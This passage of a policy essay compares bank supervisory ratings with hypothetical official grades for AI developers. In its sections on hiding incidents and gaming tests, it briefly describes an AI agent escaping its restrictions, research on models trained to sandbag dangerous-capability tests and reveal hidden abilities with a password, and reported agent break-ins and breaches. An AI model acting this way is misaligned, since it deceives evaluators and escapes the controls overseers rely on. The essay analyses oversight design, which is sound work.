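- An examiner who relied on a factor outside the official list would have to document the reason.

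The FFIEC also asked whether a 3 for management should be rare, and require extra justification, when a bank's other grades are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank was close to this situation. In the model above, requiring extra justification raises the required *p*.

A narrower test would probably have made supervisors slower to act on that bank in 2021. The losses on its securities were still small, and most of the supervisors' complaints were about its plans and procedures. By the autumn of 2022 the losses were very large, so examiners could easily have met the test a few months before the bank failed. The bank's inaction on findings would also have counted for less, because the proposal drops that factor.

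Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, supports the shift from processes to financial condition. Gould thinks the draft does too little about double counting, and the Bank Policy Institute would abolish the management grade or replace it with one for operational risks and internal controls. Banks, credit unions and supervisors complained in their comments that the draft does not define "material financial risk", as Campbell reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026). They have a point, because a bank that now argues that its managers are competent when a merger is at stake would argue instead that its risk is not material.

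The comment period closed on 17 August. The agencies were moving towards a final version in October, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), but had not adopted one by the end of that month.

### Changing what a 3 triggers

The Federal Reserve took the other route in November 2025 with its separate rating system for the largest holding companies. That system has no composite rating. Examiners grade a company's capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and the two failing grades are Deficient-1 and, for worse cases, Deficient-2. The Federal Reserve kept these grades but changed how many failing grades it takes for a company to lose its well managed status.

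| Grades in the three areas | Status before | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| No failing grade | Well managed | Well managed |
| One Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Two or three Deficient-1s | Not well managed | Not well managed |
| Any Deficient-2 | Not well managed | Not well managed |

The Federal Reserve also dropped its presumption that a company with a Deficient-1 would face an enforcement action. An examiner can now give a company's governance a failing rating without freezing its expansion, which should make it easier for examiners to be frank. This addresses the problem of high stakes more directly than the CAMELS proposal does, because it separates the warning from the penalty.

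The new rule gives a company with one failing grade less reason to fix its problems quickly. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a single Deficient-1 in August 2022, for governance and controls. Under the new rule, that grade would not have ended the group's well-managed status, and the group would have lost it only because the subsidiary bank had a 3 for management. A second Deficient-1 still removes the status, so a company that already has one will fight hard against another.

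### What a developer would have reason to hide

Grades for AI developers are hypothetical, so evidence about their side effects has to come from elsewhere. If a release depended on a grade, a developer would gain by reporting fewer incidents and by preparing its models for the tests.

Suppose again that a rating of 3 would delay a developer's model by 90 days, at a cost of $2.5 billion. The developer then discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped its restrictions, and the only evidence is in the company's own logs.

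| | Report the incident | Hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grade falls to 3 | 20% | 10%, if someone finds out |
| Cost if it does | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion plus a fine |
| Expected cost | $500 million | $250 million plus 10% of the fine |

A company that cared only about money would hide the incident unless the fine exceeded $2.5 billion. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. California's 2025 law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Doubling the chance of discovery to 20 percent would do more to encourage reporting than either penalty, because with a fine of any size, reporting the incident would then cost less than hiding it.

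Real companies also care about their reputation and their staff, some of whom would disclose what the company hid. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their own models' misbehaviour, but no official grade depended on those accounts. A company has more reason to withhold such reports when each one could delay a product.

Gaming tests is easier to document. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4, even though only prestige was at stake. A developer could also make a model look less dangerous than it is. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that developers can train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other questions, and to reveal the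 hidden ability when given a password.

Much of the preparation for a test would be honest. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack makes the model safer and will also score better. But the model may learn to refuse only requests that take the same form as the test's, and an inspector who sees just the score can't tell which has happened.

The "material financial risk" test would work poorly for AI developers. A bank with poor controls usually has capital to absorb its first losses, so examiners can measure them before the bank fails. A developer with poor security may have no losses until someone steals a model, so a regulator that waited for material harm would keep rating the developer a 2 until the theft.

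### Protecting companies that report

US aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots and other staff report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish people. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it waives the penalty when the person reported it within ten days, the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and it was the person's first in five years.

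Two features of this would be hard to copy. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity, and some incidents should affect the grade because they reveal bad security. Protection would have to be narrower. A company that reported an incident promptly could be given a deadline for repairs, and its grade would fall only if it missed the deadline. Concealing an incident would be enough for a 3, as unreliable reporting can be for a bank's management rating under the CAMELS proposal. Officials could still restrict a dangerous model immediately, whatever its developer's grade.

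In the example above, the company would report if reporting cut the chance of a rating of 3 from 20 percent to below 10 percent, even without a fine. The protection should cover an incident only once. Otherwise a company could report the same fault every month and never fix it.

### Smaller steps and later penalties

Officials could replace the single threshold with a review period that lengthens as the score falls. Suppose they score a developer out of 100 and add three days of review for each point below 80, up to 90 days. If 90 days of delay cost $2.5 billion, three days cost about $83 million, so a developer would save that much by hiding a one-point fault. With a single threshold at 80, hiding the same fault could save a developer that would otherwise score 79 the full $2.5 billion.

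The drawback is that every developer scoring between 50 and 80 would now gain a little from hiding each fault, and nobody can reliably tell a 71 from a 74. Three steps of 30 days might be a sensible compromise. Banking has a mild version of this at the other end of the scale. According to National Law Review, examiners at the OCC and the FDIC can now report minor weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which a bank need not correct or even show to its board. Such a channel lets an inspector mention a worry while the evidence is still thin.

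A regulator could also lower a grade immediately but postpone the penalty, say for 90 days. Inspectors would need less certainty to act, because a company could get a mistaken grade corrected or repair the fault before the penalty took effect. A second team could use the time to check the grade.

The company could use the grace period to rush out its next model, so the regulator would have to exempt new releases from it, and much of the high stakes would return. Delay is also harmful when events move fast. Ninety days is almost half the time between Silicon Valley Bank's downgrade in August 2022 and its failure.

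## Who could grade AI developers, and how reliably

Private groups already grade AI developers, though no law penalises a developer for a poor grade. Two of the best known are the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. Both rely mostly on public evidence, and neither can make a company answer its questions.

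### Grades that outsiders already publish

The broader of the two is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas, using the US grade-point scale (A = 4, F = 0).

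SaferAI grades only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent on one the company meets in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54 percent, about three times the median score.

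The table shows three editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index beside SaferAI's scores from July 2025. The earliest grades are from the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | Index, summer 2025 | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 35% |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) | 33% |
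| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) | 22% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- (0.87) | – |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) | 18% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) | – |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | – |

Five companies had grades from both groups in the summer of 2025, which makes ten pairs to compare. The two graders ordered eight of the pairs the same way, including all seven that involve Anthropic or OpenAI. They agreed on only one of the three pairs among Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute ranked Meta last of those three, while SaferAI ranked it first. The graders are not fully independent, because the institute now uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied.

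No regulator is known to have acted on either set of grades, but the press covers them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the latest index to report that leading developers had weakened earlier promises. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, and several indicators are much easier to satisfy for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, such as whether the company stops customers from training away a model's safeguards.

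### What a grader has to see

Five of the nine companies answered the institute's 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise the grade, since the survey gives reviewers evidence they otherwise lack and taking part is one of the indicators. Either way, the grade partly measures openness. Before punishing a company for a poor grade, a regulator would need to know whether the company was unsafe or had only disclosed too little.

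Bank examiners read a bank's loan files. The institute admits that its reviewers had to assume that official reports were true, and that they could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft because companies rarely disclose it. SaferAI's method is narrower still, because a company can improve its score by writing a better document.

A few of the institute's indicators measure opinions as much as safety. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, that called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another covers military work, though eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the panel's criticism of defence contracts is not evidence that such work makes a model unsafe. A private group may grade whatever it likes, but a US court would probably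 strike down an official grade that cost a company money for refusing to sign a petition.

Companies worry that inspectors will leak their models, and inspectors worry that a company that sees the test questions will train its model on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot that addressed both concerns. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted model and questions entered the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the results. The pilot covered one small model and one set of safety questions, which is far less than grading a company would require. But it weakens the argument that outsiders cannot test a proprietary model without exposing secrets.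 Inspectors would still need a legal right of access to the interviews and internal records that the higher AI Assurance Levels require.

### Whether two graders would agree

OpenAI's 2026 grade shows how a small difference in score can change a letter grade. The institute rounds down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts graded one area and two of them had each marked OpenAI one step higher there, its overall score would have risen by 0.02, enough for a C+. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the table of results and a C+ in the text.

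This hardly matters for a league table, but if the law attached a penalty to the boundary between a C and a C+, OpenAI's lawyers would ask for each expert's marks, which the institute keeps confidential. DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within about a year, although its two summer scores differ by only 0.10. Under a bank-style rule, it could have escaped a penalty and then incurred it again without changing much.

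The experts also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. Some found almost nothing to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave some credit because nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Setting a rule for missing evidence in advance would remove that kind of disagreement.

A regulator could measure how consistent the grades are by having two teams grade the same companies separately. The raw rate of agreement would overstate consistency, because the teams would sometimes agree by chance. Suppose each team gives a 3 or worse to six of nine developers, and they agree on whether a developer belongs in that group in seven of the nine cases. If each team had picked its six at random, they would have agreed on five on average. The real teams therefore achieved two of the four extra agreements that were possible, or 50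 percent. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa, and many would consider 0.5 only moderate. Banking has at best partly solved the same problem, since federal examiners tend to grade the same bank more harshly than state examiners do.

### Too few companies to check a grade against

Supervisors could learn how often failing banks had held good ratings only because so many banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Nobody could calculate a comparable rate for AI developers.

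Suppose that there are six developers, three with good grades and three with poor ones, and that the grades are right: a poorly graded developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident each year and a well graded one has 5 percent. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), the evidence needed is roughly

company-years in each group = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

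where *p* and *q* are the two yearly chances and 7.84 reflects those standards. The answer is about 430. Three companies supply three company-years a year, so researchers would need more than 140 years to show that the grades worked. A supervisor with 2,500 banks in each group would have enough data in about two months.

Waiting for more records would not produce a clean test of the grades. A developer in 2030 will be building different systems from those it built in 2026, so the old records would describe a different risk. A developer that avoided an accident after a poor grade also would not prove the grade wrong, just as a bank that survives a downgrade does not prove the downgrade wrong.

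The limited record is not encouraging. The Future of Life Institute published its latest index on 7 July 2026, ranking Anthropic first and OpenAI second overall, with OpenAI first in risk assessment. Later that month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which the institute reported in the same newsletter as the index. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. The two best grades therefore went to the companies with the most serious known breaches of this kind that year. The comparison is unfair to the index because both companies train unusually capable models and publish a good deal about their failures, but a regulator's grades would have the same problem.

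The reviewers' written comments were more useful than the letter grades. The reviewers had warned that companies barely examined the risks of using models internally, and that OpenAI's outside testers finished their work only after staff had used a model widely. The break-in happened during an internal test. The grades averaged six areas, which hid a poor mark for internal use.

Regulators could check grades against smaller events, which are more common than catastrophes. If each poorly graded company had 20 minor security incidents a year and each well graded one had 10, three companies in each group would have 60 incidents against 30. That gap is about three times as large as chance usually produces, so one year of data might be enough to tell the groups apart. But a company with good monitoring finds more of its own incidents, so inspectors would have to count them. Regulators could also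 test components of the grade directly, for instance by checking whether companies with good security grades do better against hired attackers. Neither check would establish that the overall grade predicts a catastrophe.

A grade can still summarise what inspectors saw, so I would not conclude that grading is pointless. But a developer could always argue, correctly, that nobody had shown that its grade predicted anything.

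### An industry body with a government supervisor

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would resemble Finra, and Claims Journal reported on a regulator that would also resemble it. The Treasury backed a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already supervises Finra.

Brokers that deal with the public must by law belong to Finra, a self-regulatory organisation that can examine, fine or expel them. The SEC approves Finra's rules and hears appeals. A similar body for AI developers could hire engineers at market salaries and change its tests faster than a government department.

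Finra has more than 3,000 member firms, however, and no single one matters much to its budget. If five AI developers shared the cost of a grader equally, each would supply a fifth of the money, and the grader would be reluctant to offend any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. It adds that any requirement for government review is only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allow.

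In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) similarly draws on finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Nuclear power offers a more hopeful precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and gives it a confidential grade from 1 to 5. The utilities' mutual insurer considers the grade when setting premiums. The industry is small, its members can't easily leave, and every operator knows that one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have some of that shared interest, but they compete much harder than utilities do. The nuclear institute also has the backing of a federal regulator that can shut a plant.

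The Finra-like plan seems to have lost momentum. In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon converge on it. In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework for AI and warned that large developers must not capture their regulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he also opposed any liability exemption for developers. Two weeks later, the White House chose a voluntary agreement.

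### The auditors of the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It fills one page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking.
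2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An outside auditor that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent directors that reads the audits and enforces repairs.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were considering giving it legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

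Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have its board committee meet by the same date.

These auditors will see more than the Future of Life Institute can, but they will not produce a grade like a bank's supervisory rating. Each company hires its own auditor, so standards may differ, and the reports go to the company's directors. The closest equivalent in banking is the accounting firm that audits a bank's books. Examiners read its work but do not treat it as a rating. Officials could get closer to a rating by requiring all auditors to use the same scale and send their reports to the government.

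### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess those developers and report on them every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

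Of the candidates, this office is the closest to a public examiner of AI companies, and it is part of the department that already supervises New York's state-chartered banks. But the act sets no scale of grades, and its penalties are fines for violations, not for a poor overall assessment. The office could still publish comparable assessments each year, and legislators might eventually attach consequences to them, as Congress did with CAMELS ratings. The office has no record yet, and a single state would struggle to hire enough specialists to judge the world's best-funded laboratories.

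### The missing statute

If one of these bodies gave a developer a 4 next year, nothing would follow automatically, because no US law attaches consequences to a developer's grade. Bank ratings have force because statutes such as section 1820(d), on examination intervals, refer to them.

If an agency filled the gap by interpreting a general power broadly, a compute cap based on that interpretation could easily fail in court, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended federal judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A private body could not simply take on the job either. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, that Finra probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private grader would face the same objection if its rating of 4 stopped a company from releasing its products.

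The government can restrict AI developers without grading them, as it did with export controls in June 2026. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what standard a company had to meet for a broad release. The White House has since developed a voluntary review of individual models rather than developers. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, companies may submit a model for up to 30 days of government testing of its cyber capabilities before release.

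A statute that tied restrictions to a developer's grade would have to specify at least who gives the grade, what it measures, which grades trigger which restrictions, and how a company can appeal. It would also have to give inspectors access to the evidence. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supplies some of these parts. It proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum safety standards and assure the public that companies meet them. The regulator could also intervene in an emergency that its standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review. Checking companies against standards instead of grading them avoids arguments over whether a company deserves a 2 or a 3, but it gives less warning when a company is slowly getting worse.

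Assessments of AI developers could carry consequences without a new statute, through either Federal Trade Commission orders or private contracts. The Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Such cases often end in a consent order, which can require regular outside assessments and is enforceable in court with fines. Like a bank's cease-and-desist order, it would bind a single company after proof or settlement. Private contracts could also attach consequences to a grade. Loan agreements often raise a company's interest rate if its credit rating falls, and a cloud provider or an insurer could similarly tie contract terms to a developer's grade.

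Credit ratings also show the risk of writing private grades into law. US rules relied on them for decades, while bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Many top-rated mortgage securities then collapsed in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules.

### Secret grades or public ones

The main reason for keeping bank ratings secret is the fear of a run, which does not apply to AI developers because they have no depositors. Customers who learned of a poor grade might move to a rival over some months. That would hurt the company without suddenly destroying it, and a regulator might want that pressure. Investors could react faster, and a grade of 4 might greatly raise the cost of capital for a developer that needs new funding every year to pay for chips. Even so, the case for secrecy is much weaker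 than it is for banks.

Security is the exception, because a public 4 for protection against model theft would show foreign intelligence services which company to target. A regulator could publish the overall grade and withhold the security grade until the company had fixed the problem, but readers could infer a poor security grade if the overall grade were much worse than the published components. The regulator would do better to leave security out of the published overall grade.

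Ratings would also be hard to keep secret with so few companies. The Federal Reserve can publish the share of large banks with poor ratings without revealing much about any one of them. If an AI regulator announced that one of five developers was rated 4, journalists would identify it within days. Release delays would also reveal the rating, because people would notice that one company's models reached the public three months after its rivals'.

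Publishing grades also lets outsiders examine them. They can follow the Future of Life Institute's grades from one edition to the next, see that OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and compare the ranking with SaferAI's. Researchers can do this with CAMELS ratings only with the agencies' permission. Nobody can validate a developer grade statistically, so public debate about the evidence behind it is one of the few checks available.

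Publishing grades also puts more pressure on the grader. Companies would campaign against a poor grade, and officials might hesitate to give one to a national champion. Confidential grades allow blunter conversations, which is one reason the nuclear institute keeps its grades private. Examiners could speak bluntly and still publish grades by giving the company a confidential draft with their full reasons, allowing perhaps 30 days for corrections, and then publishing the grade with a shorter explanation.
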